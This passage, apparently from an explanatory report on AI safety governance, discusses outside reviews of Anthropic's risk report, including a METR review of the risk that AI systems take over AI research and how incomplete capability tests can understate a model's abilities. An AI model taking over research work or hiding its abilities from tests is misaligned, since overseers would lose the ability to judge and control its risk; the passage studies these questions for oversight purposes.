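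The review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. None of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 assessment promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

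METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI systems take over AI research. METR again agreed, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to be well below the level at which a catastrophe becomes likely. This gap gives developers some protection against incomplete elicitation, because a test can understate a model's abilities somewhat without hiding a catastrophic one. The protection shrinks as models approach the dangerous level, so tests that were complete enough for one model may not be for the next.
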